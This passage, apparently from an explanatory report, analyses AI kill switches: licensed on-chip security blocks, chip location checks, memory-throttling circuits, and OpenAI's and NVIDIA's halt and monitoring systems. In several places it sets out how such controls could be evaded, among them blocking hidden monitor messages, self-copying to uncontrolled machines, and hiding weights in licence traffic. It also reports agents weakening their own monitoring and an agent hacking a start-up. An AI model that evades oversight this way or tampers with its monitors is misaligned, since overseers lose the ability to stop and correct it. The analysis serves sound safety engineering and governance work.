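In converter terms, a security block is a fail-safe actuator in fixed hardware. It checks whether a signature is genuine but doesn't detect danger, and whoever holds the private key decides whether the chip may run. Safe torque off doesn't measure anything either, but the conditions that trigger it, such as an open guard door, are far easier to detect than a dangerous program.

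The switch would therefore help little in an incident like the one in 2026, when an OpenAI agent under test hacked a start-up. OpenAI's chips would presumably have had valid licences, so the authority would first have had to learn of the attack, and the agent might have finished long before the allowance ran out. OpenAI could have stopped its own servers much sooner. The design is better suited to chips whose owners won't cooperate.

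One thing the authority can measure is roughly where a chip is. A server sends the chip a random challenge and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives after a time t puts the chip within a distance of

$$d\le\frac{ct}{2}$$

where c is the speed of light. A reply after 4 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. This is a non-learned test of a physical quantity, like the tests in a converter. Network delays can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn that an owner could still cheat by copying the chip's secret key to a chip in another place.

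*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that new chips have to prove their location to work. The Chip Security Act, still before the US Congress in November 2026, would require some form of location tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirement "potentially infeasible". However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors said NVIDIA, a member of the association, had privately acknowledged that it could track its chips.

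Petrie's main design needs a way to identify chips, because the random numbers don't show which chip they came from. An owner with approval for 1,000 chips could submit numbers from 1,000 smuggled ones instead. The licences would limit how much the owner could compute, but not on which chips. A variant that replaces the random number with a block's own ID and a counter would solve this, because each licence would then work on only one block.

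*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that the people an AI agent affects should decide whether it gets a licence. Supporters and objectors contribute a special currency, and each side's score is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. Five supporters who give 4 each score (5 × 2)² = 100, while one objector who gives 36 scores only 36. If net support is high enough, a signed licence releases computing time for the agent. The proposal excludes catastrophic and irreversible harm, so others would still have to make the hardest decisions about a kill switch.

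### The reliability cost of 10,000 blocks

Any block can disrupt the chip, so adding blocks also makes accidental stops more likely. Suppose each block has a one-in-a-million chance per year of failing shut, meaning that it disables its logic despite a valid licence. The chance that at least one of 10,000 blocks does so is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}\approx1\%$$

A cluster of 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek used to train V3, would lose about 20 a year. A data centre with 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000, or nearly three a day. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a small rate of false alerts could be a serious problem in a cluster of thousands of chips.

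| Yearly chance that a block fails shut | Chips stopped per year with 1,000 blocks each | With 10,000 blocks | With 100,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

The rate of one in a million per year is an assumption, and it is 8,760 times lower than the one in a million per hour in the safe torque off example. But the blocks contain only 0.5% of the chip's transistors. If they fail no more often per transistor than the rest of the chip, they would raise its failure rate by about 0.5%, for example from 5% to 5.025% a year.

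Designers could give the chip spare paths around a stuck block, but an attacker could use those paths too.

A block can also fail open, which lets its logic run without a licence. This fault causes no symptoms, because the other 9,999 blocks can still stop the chip. To find it, engineers would have to license every block except the one being tested and check that the chip makes errors, much as technicians test each channel of safe torque off separately.

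### What all the blocks share

Thousands of independent blocks would practically never all fail open by chance. Common-cause failures matter far more, as they do for the channels of safe torque off.

| What the blocks share | What could go wrong | Petrie's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Private key | A thief could license every chip, or a loss could stop them all | Several key holders, backups, separate keys for different batches |
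| Circuit design | One flaw could unlock or disable every block | Several different designs on each chip |
| Signature method | A quantum computer might forge licences | Other methods, including blocks without cryptography |
| Supply chain | Someone could add a hidden bypass during design or manufacture | Audits, and taking apart a sample of chips |

The designs could be very different from one another. In the version without cryptography, for example, each block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits, and the random number specifies which 50 of them a licence must contain. Each licence reveals part of the secret, and 100 licences could reveal up to half of it, so Petrie would use monthly licences for these blocks.

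*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) quotes guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that diverse technology protects against shared failures, including those from supply-chain attacks. NIST adds that the extra complexity can lead to mistakes. On this chip, diversity makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent accidental stops. If half the blocks use one design and half another, an attacker who defeats one design still faces 5,000 working blocks, but a flaw that makes either design fail shut can stop the chip.

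Ansari regards a compromised supply chain as a more serious threat from governments than physical tampering, because one hidden change can reach a whole production run. Taking apart a sample of chips helps if inspectors can recognise the change. If it is in every chip, they need to examine only one. If it is in 1% of them, they need about 300 for a 95% chance of including an altered chip:

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx95\%$$

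Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, conclude that no single technique gives enough protection against tampering during chip design and manufacture.

### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., rejected kill switches in chips altogether in August 2025. A Chinese regulator had recently summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber calls kill switches a gift to hackers and points out that the company's GPUs run in CT scanners and air-traffic radar. He compares building one in to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. NVIDIA accepts software for monitoring GPUs if the user knows about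 it and consents.

Reber's main technical argument is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Petrie's blocks avoid this within the chip, but the private key is still a single point of failure unless several parties share control of it. The argument is therefore strongest against the system that issues licences.

Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. CNAS (2024), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had already argued that hardware controls can be good or bad, citing Apple's Secure Enclave as a good one because it ensures that only legitimate firmware and operating systems run on a device. The Clipper comparison fits Petrie's design imperfectly. Clipper let the government read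 messages, whereas the authority in Petrie's design receives only random numbers, though a flaw could still let someone disable the chips.

The parking-brake comparison is accurate, and supporters of licensing want that kind of control over a limited class of chips. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) would apply it mainly to the data-centre AI chips that export controls already cover. This would leave out most medical scanners, though a hospital could still be affected if it depends on a model running in a data centre.

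Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political. Countries that import chips will resist giving a foreign government the power to turn them off. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, can inspect nuclear plants but can't shut them down remotely. Requiring several governments to approve a stop might reassure importers, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

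NVIDIA opposes some kinds of kill switch, but in September 2026 it announced a hardware one for AI agents, as Lacsina reports in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*.

### Stolen keys, lost keys and data leaving the site

Petrie's main defence against theft is to require several independent parties to sign each licence. If six of nine key holders must sign, a thief needs six keys, but any four holders can stop every chip by refusing to sign or by losing their keys. Backup copies of the keys reduce the risk of loss but increase the risk of theft.

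The damage from a key theft would be permanent for existing chips, because the checking key is part of the circuit. If the checking key were in firmware, the manufacturer could replace it through an update. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key would unlock only one batch.

The random numbers also have to leave the data centre, which worries operators who keep their most sensitive systems off the internet. Petrie estimates the data at about 10 kilobytes. But at 128 bits each, the numbers from 10,000 blocks come to 160 kilobytes per chip, or about 330 megabytes for a cluster of 2,048 chips. Random numbers look like encrypted data, so a spy could try to hide a model's weights among them. A model with 27 billion weights, at one byte each, would fit into just over 80 renewals.

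The operator could detect much of this by checking the length of each message, since every block needs to send only 16 bytes. A spy who replaced genuine numbers would soon stop the chips, because the returning licences wouldn't match. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) adds that a chip can check its licence offline and that renewals can be delivered by hand. Hand delivery would be a chore with licences that last for days and impossible with a one-minute signal.

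### Firmware licences, operating licences and embedded blocks

Petrie's 2024 design puts the licence check in firmware, so a manufacturer could add it to chips already in use. Each licence is valid for one chip and a set number of clock cycles, and the chip halts when they run out. Petrie expected this to be simpler than NVIDIA's limiter for cryptocurrency mining, because the chip doesn't need to identify the program it is running. The H100 already rejects unauthorised or outdated firmware. A basic version might take three months to develop, and a sturdier one might take six.

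The firmware version has some of the mining limiter's weaknesses. If the manufacturer signs and releases one faulty version, chips that keep it could stay unlocked indefinitely, as happened with NVIDIA's driver 470.05. The chip also has to record which licences it has used, and its secure memory may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. At one bit per weekly licence, 100 bits would last less than two years. Owners could also stockpile licences, so Petrie suggests requiring proof that they have used the old ones before issuing more. Embedded blocks avoid this because each licence has to match a block's current number.

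CNAS proposed a stronger version in January 2024. A hardened security module on each chip would block operation unless the chip's operating licence and firmware were up to date, so owners would have to install repairs. CNAS would start with firmware, then make tampering leave visible evidence, and finally try to make tampering impossible. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* called this the "proposed ultimate kill switch", but noted that existing versions still needed hardening.

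Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 kinds of hardware control as currently deployable, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. It rates embedded off switches as in need of research and development, meaning that they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. It gives remote disablement the same technical rating but rates it as politically speculative.

| | Firmware licence | CNAS operating licence | Embedded blocks |
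|---|---|---|---|
| Where the check happens | Firmware | One security module | Thousands of circuits within the chip's logic |
| What an attacker has to defeat | One program | One hardened module | Most of the blocks |
| Development time | About a year, including chips already sold | 18 months to 4 years | Years, with no detailed estimate |
| Closest rating in Ansari's taxonomy | Near-term, using existing security features | Research and development needed to resist governments | Research and development needed |

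Ansari prefers to concentrate protection against the strongest attackers in one sealed enclosure, because Petrie's blocks have no common barrier around them. However, a single enclosure is a single point of failure. Ma and Forzani object that shutting a chip down completely is too drastic for many threats, and their design slows the chip instead.

Of these mechanisms, only firmware can be added to chips that people already own. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of uncontrolled chips grows with every year of delay. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, the controls would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

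Gomes replies that controls can be useful before they cover every chip. The Montreal Protocol, for example, phased out ozone-damaging chemicals over several years. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had security blocks, the older chips' share of the total after m months would be at most

$$2^{-m/10}$$

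or 19% after two years and under 4% after four. But the older chips would still work, and better software would make them more useful. If training efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, then after four years they could train models that would originally have needed about 1,300 times as much computation.

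## A design for slowing AI chips in steps

Petrie's security blocks leave a chip either working or stopped. In July 2026 Ma and Forzani, with Malek and Wentzlaff of Princeton University, proposed circuits that slow a GPU in steps while it keeps running, which is closer to how a converter's current limit works. An operator could use them to restrain a suspect model without shutting down everything else on the chip. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act also provides for graduated measures.

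The circuits restrict the chip's memory but not its arithmetic units. This works because a language model depends on memory differently when it processes a prompt than when it generates an answer.

### Prefill and decode

A language model first reads the whole prompt at once, in a phase called prefill. It then writes the answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode, and each token depends on the ones before it. Patel and Singh explain in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) that the speed of arithmetic limits prefill and the speed of memory limits decode.

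The A100, the NVIDIA chip that Ma and Forzani simulated, shows how big the difference is. It can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and fetch about 2 trillion bytes a second from its main memory. To keep its arithmetic units busy, a program therefore has to do

$$\frac{312\times10^{12}}{2.0\times10^{12}}=156\text{ operations per byte}$$

A 16-bit weight takes up 2 bytes, and each token needs one multiplication and one addition with it. Decode for a single user therefore does about one operation per byte of weights read, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Prefill with a 4,096-token prompt uses each weight 4,096 times, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Serving 128 users together raises decode to 128 operations per byte, which is still slightly too few to make arithmetic the bottleneck.

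AI agents spend most of their time in decode. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak et al., 2026) tested agents on two H100 GPUs and found that decode took 91.0 to 98.6% of the model's working time. Prefill took little time because the server stored its work on earlier text and rarely had to repeat it. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (Arif, Maurya et al., 2026) found that decode's share was above 99% for models that write out long chains of reasoning. A control that slowed only prefill would hardly affect these systems.

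### Four controls on the chip's memory

Each core of a GPU has a small working memory called shared memory. All the cores use a larger level-2 cache, which keeps copies of recently used data so that the cores don't have to wait for the slower main memory. Ma and Forzani tried ten ways of restricting the memory system in Accel-Sim, a program that simulates a GPU cycle by cycle, and selected four.

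The cache latency control delays each request before the cache handles it. During prefill, a core usually has other work to do while it waits, but during decode it has much less, so it stalls.

The cache size control has almost the opposite effect. The simulated cache has 16 places, called ways, where it can put a given piece of data, and the control closes some of them to new data. Prefill slows down because the cores keep reusing the same blocks of numbers and now have to fetch them again from main memory. Decode reuses so little data that a smaller cache makes almost no difference.

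The cache bandwidth control limits how often the cache can send data to the cores. The last control acts on the shared memory inside each core, which has 32 banks that can all respond in the same cycle. This control puts the banks into groups and lets only one bank in each group respond at a time.

| Control at its strongest setting | Prefill speed lost | Decode speed lost | Flip-flops needed |
|---|---|---|---|
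| Cache latency, eight times longer | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Cache size, 2 of 16 ways open | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Cache bandwidth, one-eighth | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Shared memory, 4 of 32 banks at once | 63% | 17% | None |

These results are for one typical matrix multiplication from each phase. Ma and Forzani also added up the main calculations in three complete models, including DeepSeek-V3, and found the same pattern.

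None of the four controls slows both phases severely, so an operator would need to combine at least two. In most pairs that Ma and Forzani tested, the combined slowdown was less than the product of the two separate slowdowns, because one bottleneck partly hid the other. But a smaller cache and slower main memory together slowed prefill by more than the product, because a smaller cache sends more requests to main memory.

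### The rate limiter, cycle by cycle

The cache bandwidth control is the closest of the four to a current limiter. The simulated cache has 40 banks, each with its own limiter at the output. If the operator sets the interval to eight cycles, the limiter works as follows:

1. A counter goes up by one on every clock cycle.
2. When it reaches eight, the limiter gains one credit and the counter returns to zero.
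3. If the bank has data to send and the limiter has a credit, the data goes out and the credit is spent.
4. If the limiter has no credit, the data waits in a buffer until the next one.

A bank that could send data on every cycle would take 8,000 cycles to send what used to take 1,000, but a bank that sends data only once every 20 cycles would not slow down. This is probably why decode, which spends much of its time waiting for main memory, loses only 19%.

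The limiter can store one credit. Without a stored credit, data that became ready just after a permitted cycle would have to wait for the next one, even if the bank had been idle for a long time.

A flip-flop stores one bit. Each limiter needs three flip-flops for the counter, one for the credit and 256 for the buffer, so the limiters for all 40 banks need 10,400. The four controls together need 26,200. At roughly 20 transistors per flip-flop, that is about 0.001% of the A100's 54 billion transistors, compared with 0.5% of an H100 for Petrie's blocks. The count leaves out any circuit that receives and checks the operator's orders.

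The figure for the latency control looks too low. It allows for delays of up to 1,600 cycles but gives each bank room for only one waiting request. With such a buffer, a bank could accept a new request only once every 1,600 cycles, and prefill would lose far more than 3%. To delay requests without blocking the ones behind them, a bank needs room for every request that arrives during the delay. At one request every ten cycles, that means 160 requests per bank, or

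$$160\times256\times40\approx1.6\text{ million bits}$$

in total. This is about 0.2 megabytes, which is still small next to the A100's 40-megabyte cache. The control would be cheap, but it would need much more storage than 10,680 flip-flops.

### Response times

The circuits change level within a cycle or at the next request, but the program takes longer to settle at its new speed. At the strongest setting, prefill settles in about 5,000 cycles with the shared-memory control and 5,000 to 7,000 with the bandwidth control. It takes about 80,000 cycles with the cache size control, because data already in the closed ways remains usable until the program moves on to other data.

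Ma and Forzani convert 80,000 cycles to about 50 milliseconds on an A100 running at 1,410 megahertz. The correct figure is

$$\frac{80{,}000}{1.41\times10^{9}}\approx57\text{ microseconds}$$

which is almost 900 times shorter. At the same clock speed, the other two controls settle in roughly 3.5 to 5 microseconds, about as fast as the hardware trips on imperix's laboratory converters. There is no comparable figure for the latency control, because the measure that Ma and Forzani used, instructions completed per cycle, doesn't fully capture how decode slows down.

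All of these times are negligible if a person has to decide when to use the controls.

### How accurate the simulation is

Ma and Forzani measured a real A100 to choose typical calculations, but they simulated all the slowdowns in Accel-Sim, whose results can be badly wrong for individual programs. *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores* (2025) compared Accel-Sim with a real RTX A6000, a card from the A100's generation, on 143 benchmarks. The error was at least 100% on ten of them and reached 543% on the worst.

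The simulator is also inaccurate on language-model calculations. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation*, found an average error of 34% on them across four GPUs, including the A800, a version of the A100 for China. They reduced the error to 24% by working out how the real caches behave and correcting the simulator.

Comparing two runs of the same simulator cancels out some errors, but it may not do so here, because Ma and Forzani's controls change the memory system, which is the part that Wang and colleagues had to correct. If the simulated running time after a fivefold slowdown were wrong by 34% in either direction, the real slowdown would be between 3.3 and 6.7 times, and the loss of speed between 70 and 85%. The main result would still hold. The two 3% figures are less certain, because a much smaller error could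 mean that the true values are 10%.

Ma and Forzani expect the controls to work on newer GPUs, which have the same kinds of memory, but they didn't simulate one. The older version of Accel-Sim couldn't have simulated one well. Pan, An and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting the Next Generation of Asynchronous, Distributed GPUs for the AI Era*, adapted it to the H100 and found an error of 46% on matrix multiplications. Their new version, published in August, has an average error of 13.5% on the H100 and 8.9% on the newer B200, so the controls can now be properly tested in simulation on these GPUs.

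### What an 80% cut does to an agent

A model running at a fifth of its normal speed takes five hours to do an hour's work. An agent's task may take less than five times as long, because the controls don't slow the commands the agent runs on other processors. In one configuration that Yuan and colleagues tested, the agent spent 28.7% of its time using tools, mainly to search and read the web.

The table shows how a one-hour task would change if decode took 95% of the model's own working time.

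| How the agent spends the hour | With the latency control | With the cache size control |
|---|---|---|
| 57 minutes decode, 3 minutes prefill | 4.8 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes |
| 41 minutes decode, 2 minutes prefill, 17 minutes tools | 3.7 hours | 1 hour 9 minutes |

An operator who chose the cache size control would barely slow the agent, even though both controls can cut a phase's speed by 80%.

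Extra chips can make up for the slowdown. Five chips at one-fifth speed do as much work as one full-speed chip if the job splits into independent parts, such as looking for weaknesses in five companies' networks. A single chain of reasoning is harder to split. Arif and colleagues found that dividing a model among several GPUs brings less than proportional gains because the GPUs must keep exchanging results. One agent working on one problem would therefore need more than five slowed chips to regain its old speed.

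Slowing an agent also helps only if people use the extra time. Suppose they need T hours to find the agent and stop it completely, and the agent needs another H hours at full speed to do serious harm. A fivefold slowdown then prevents the harm only when

$$H<T<5H$$

If people need two hours to respond, the slowdown lets them stop attacks that would otherwise have taken between 24 minutes and two hours. A faster attack still succeeds, and people would have stopped a slower one without the controls. An agent that is slowed rather than stopped can also copy itself to a machine that lacks the controls. Graded slowing therefore makes most sense when an alarm is uncertain and stopping a useful service by mistake would do a lot of harm.

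### Which programs the controls slow

Ma and Forzani present their controls as selective. They tested six other GPU programs, covering scientific computing, graphics and format conversion, and most lost far less speed than the language-model calculations. The main exception was a grid calculation that relies on shared memory. Turning off some of the chip's cores, by contrast, slowed nearly everything they tested.

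Six programs is a small sample, and work by Pan and colleagues suggests that others would do worse. The H100's cache has two halves that often store copies of the same data, which leaves less room for other data. In simulation, a graph-analysis program took 24% longer with the split cache than with a single undivided one. A calculation from an image-recognition model also ran about a fifth faster on the undivided cache. The part of prefill that they tested took almost the same time on both.

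In that comparison, losing some of the cache hurt the other programs but not the language model. This doesn't refute Ma and Forzani, who cut the cache much more and tested mainly matrix multiplications. They also found that the effect of cache size on prefill has a threshold, so a mild cut may barely affect it. The cache size control could therefore be least selective at its mildest settings, which an operator would presumably try first.

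The controls distinguish only between patterns of memory use, so in a data centre full of language models they would slow all the models on the affected chips, whatever their users were doing.

For an AI kill switch, a blunter control might be better. One of the six controls that Ma and Forzani didn't select slows the clock of the network that connects the cores to the cache. At one-eighth speed, it cut prefill by 87% and decode by 59%, so a single control affected both phases. It slows all data movement on the chip, but so would any emergency measure that had to work without detecting which phase the model was in. NVIDIA's power brake already slows a GPU's core clock in response to an outside signal, though with fewer steps.

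### Ways around the slowdown

Ma and Forzani argue that software can't get around a physical limit. The controls are invisible to programs, and the matrix software in their tests already adapts to the resources it has. If a model switched to a smaller version of itself to run faster, it would become less capable, which is the purpose of the controls.

The argument holds if nobody can alter the chip or reach the controls, as Ma and Forzani assume. But software can change which part of the memory system it depends on, as their tests show. They varied the number of tokens the chip processes together from 128 to 4,096. The latency control worked well at the low end and the other three controls at the high end, with the changeover between about 512 and 1,024 tokens.

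Speculative decoding, a common technique, would move a program along that range. A small model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass. With 128 users and eight guesses for each, the large model would process 1,024 tokens together, and the latency control would lose much of its effect. The operator could add a second control, but would first have to find out that the program had changed.

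Long conversations may also weaken the latency control. For each new token, the model rereads stored data about all the earlier ones, a step called attention, which takes longer as the conversation grows. Ma and Forzani found that attention during decode was far less sensitive to cache latency than matrix multiplication was. This hardly affected their overall result because attention took up little of the running time. However, they tested conversations of at most 4,096 tokens, whereas the software-engineering agents that Yuan and colleagues studied built up 69,000 to 80,000 on average.

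According to Patel and Singh, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 needs a 1.3-gigabyte key-value cache for about 4,000 tokens. At 75,000 tokens, the cache would grow to about 24 gigabytes, and the caches of six such agents would together take up more memory than the model's 140 gigabytes of weights. Attention would then account for much of the work, and the latency control would probably cut speed by less than 80%.

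On newer chips such as the H100, a program can also fetch a block of data from the cache once and send it to several cores. In simulations by Pan and colleagues, programs that fetched separate copies ran up to 2.64 times faster when the cache had more bandwidth, while those that shared data among eight cores gained little. Programs that share data would presumably also slow down less if an operator reduced the bandwidth.

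Some AI chips have no level-2 cache to restrict, so they would need different controls. Groq's chips, as Patel and Singh describe them, keep all their data in fast on-chip memory and follow a schedule that software works out in advance. Huawei's Ascend 910 does have a shared level-2 cache, according to *LLaMCAT* (2025), so a similar design might work there.

### The missing trigger

Ma and Forzani's circuits are only actuators, so something else has to detect danger and send the signal that sets their level.

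Two undergraduate theses from April 2026 developed parts of the system further. In *The AI Kill Switch*, Malek (2026) wrote a circuit description of the shared-memory control detailed enough for engineers to produce a chip layout from it. In *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) designed a receiver for orders from an outside monitor and tested it with two small GPU designs. No one has yet built a chip with any of these circuits.

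In Forzani's design, the order is an encrypted 64-byte message. The receiver monitors data on its way to memory, checks the message with a secret key and rejects repeated messages. The check takes about 1,376 cycles, or one microsecond at the A100's clock speed, and the cryptographic circuit takes up less than a millionth of the chip's area.

The message has to pass through a system that the AI may control, so Forzani tried hiding it in ordinary sentences. A statistical test could still pick out these sentences as unusual, and a model that recognised them might be able to block them.

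The secret key is another weakness. Unlike the checking key in Petrie's main design, it is shared by the chip and the monitor, so someone who extracted it could forge orders. Because a valid message toggles the switch, a forger could presumably lift a slowdown as well as impose one.

The receiver is also not fail-safe, since the chip runs at full speed until a message arrives. Petrie's licences would solve this if a chip dropped to a fifth of its speed when its licence expired. A short network failure would then slow a data centre instead of halting it, so the authority could issue licences that expired within minutes. The drawback is that the owner of a smuggled chip would keep a fifth of its computing power indefinitely.

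## Halt systems built by companies and required by lawmakers

By late 2026, AI companies had built systems, almost entirely in software, that monitor for danger and stop a model. Lawmakers were drafting rules on when a government could demand a stop.

### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs on the company's research computers. It stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), gives the sequence:

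1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model under study.
2. If it finds a possible problem, it raises an alert or pauses the job itself, depending on the risk.
3. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated.
4. The next time the job asks the model to generate something, the inference engine, the software that runs the model on the chips, checks whether the job still has permission.
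5. If it doesn't, the engine refuses the request.

The delay occurs because the system caches recent permissions instead of checking every request, so a job can keep generating for a while after Control Room has withdrawn its permission. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate. Halving the time a permission stays in the cache would shorten the delay but roughly double the number of checks. Chip licences involve the same trade-off.

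At 48 tokens a second, the speed that Luo and colleagues measured on their Blackwell server, an agent writes about 1,700 tokens in 35 seconds, enough for many short commands. A training job that runs 1,000 agents in parallel would write about 1.7 million. Refusing the next request also doesn't stop programs that the agent has already started on other machines, or a copy of the model running outside OpenAI's computers.

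Like safe torque off, the design is fail-safe. If Control Room breaks down or someone switches it off, the inference engine refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns. The drawback is that an outage at Control Room halts all of OpenAI's frontier research at once. According to 凤凰网, the system also refuses requests if someone tampers with it, but that protection depends on detecting the tampering. An attacker who could make Control Room keep approving a terminated job would defeat the stop without causing an outage.

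OpenAI's public products don't run through Control Room. They have a more centralised structure and their own means of taking a model offline.

### A learned detector and a simple one

Control Room depends on learned detectors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes classifiers that monitor a model's internal state and pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. Other monitors read the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use. Detection is the resource-intensive part of this system, whereas a converter's detector may be a single resistor.

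People still help decide how to respond to some alerts. The commentator Goryachev (2026) reports that in September OpenAI described a 30-minute window for verifying an alert, with fully autonomous shutdown as the goal. If verification took the full 30 minutes, staff would take about 50 times as long as the halt system. A faster cache would barely help in that case, and letting the monitor stop jobs by itself would make its false alarms more disruptive.

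The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI trains its models without internet access, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet. This is much easier to detect than a harmful connection on a computer that is normally online, because any connection is a fault and a simple rule can detect it without judging the model's purpose. A converter's protection works in close to the same way, except that OpenAI had to restrict the environment first.

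A model can't stay isolated from other systems after release, because most customers want it to connect to those systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore relies on containment during research, close monitoring when staff use the model, and further safeguards against misuse and misalignment once customers are using it.

OpenAI's Control Room stops jobs across a cluster by having one program refuse another's request, without a fixed circuit. In September 2025, 14 months before OpenAI announced the system, its hardware chief, Richard Ho, had asked for something closer to a fixed circuit (Dataconomy, *OpenAI hardware chief calls for kill switches to counter devious AI models*, September 2025). TechRadar's *The models are really devious* lists the measures: real-time kill switches built into AI clusters, telemetry (automatic status readings) to reveal abnormal behaviour, and secure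 execution paths in processors and accelerators. Ho wanted monitoring to be a permanent feature of the hardware instead of a tool for finding bugs.

### NVIDIA's Sentry

Monitoring software is of little use if the agent it watches can change it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to keep them safe. NVIDIA addresses this problem by running the monitor on a separate processor.

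An AI agent consists of a model and an ordinary program that sends the model text, receives its replies and carries out the commands in them. In NVIDIA's arrangement, the program runs on a general-purpose processor, and its only route to the model passes through a BlueField-4, a networking chip with its own processors and memory. Sentry runs on this chip. If Sentry blocks the route, the program receives no further commands from the model.

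NVIDIA (2026) describes two detectors. DOCA Tower is a gateway that decrypts the agent's traffic, compares each request with written rules and forwards only those the rules allow. DOCA Argus reads the memory of the computer on which the agent runs. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, it examines selected pieces of memory and takes information only from the data structures of the kernel, the innermost layer of the operating system. It can therefore look for an unexpected program without relying on the agent to report what is running.

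Some of these tests are exact. Sentry can compare the hash of an agent's software package with an approved value. Changing even one character changes the hash, so the test needs no judgement or training data. But it only establishes that the software is the approved version, and an agent running approved software can still follow a harmful instruction from the model.

Other tests are learned. An AI-generated summary above NVIDIA's article mentions specialised AI models that classify the agent's communications and look for drift in its behaviour. They can work inline, where each request waits for the verdict, or out of band, where they examine traffic without delaying it. Working inline delays every harmless request but can block the first harmful one, which may get through if the classifier works out of band.

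Lacsina reports NVIDIA's claim that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to cross its boundary. At 48 tokens a second, a model takes about 21 milliseconds to write each token, so a quarantine that took 5 milliseconds would usually begin before the next token. The claim is plausible for a rule that forbids an address or a program, but it can't apply to every response because Sentry can also leave the decision to others. Lockwood explains in *Vera BlueField-4 STX* that the BlueField-4 either refuses a request in its own silicon or notifies an outside security system. After a notification, the speed of the response depends on that system or the person watching it.

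Sentry is updatable software. NVIDIA calls it a "security software framework" and builds it on its own DOCA platform, which companies also use for networking and storage. NVIDIA distributes Argus as a numbered version of about 350 megabytes, last updated in July 2026. The silicon enforces rules set by software, much as many converter chips enforce limits set in registers.

Even if software can change a protection, the protected system may not be able to. The server in Chen and Oswald's attack could reach its own regulator's settings, but an agent with full administrator rights on its computer shouldn't have that kind of access to the BlueField-4. The agent might still get in with a stolen password for the system that manages the BlueField-4s, or through a flaw in Argus or the gateway. One faulty update from NVIDIA could also affect every customer that installs it, as its mistaken mining driver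 did.

### Rules about access instead of danger

NVIDIA pairs Sentry with OpenShell, a software layer in which each agent runs. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the agent starts with no permissions, and the operator grants only those its task needs. A supervisor outside the agent checks outgoing requests. For some common kinds of traffic, it can let an agent read from a service but not write to it. The supervisor also keeps the real passwords and inserts them only after a request has passed the checks.

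Suppose a hospital uses an agent to summarise patient records, and the operator lets it read the record system and nothing else. If the agent tries to change a record or contact another hospital, the supervisor blocks the action. It does so whether the agent is malfunctioning, obeying a criminal or trying to help, just as a crowbar circuit responds to a voltage rise whatever the cause. A power meter on the GPU could not have detected the attempt.

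The difficulty then falls to the person who writes the permissions, because an agent allowed to send email can send a fraudulent one, and an agent allowed to write software can write a virus. OpenShell includes a program that uses formal logic to check whether permissions stay within boundaries the operator has chosen. If they don't, the program gives an example of an action that would violate those boundaries. This can reveal a permission the operator granted by accident, but not a harmful use of one the operator meant to grant.

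Both layers help an owner who wants to control the agent. A customer can grant broad permissions or leave Sentry out, and neither layer affects an agent that runs on someone else's equipment, so Lacsina calls the system a safety net and not a universal off switch. The system is consistent with NVIDIA's opposition to kill switches in its GPUs, since the customer decides what Sentry may stop.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

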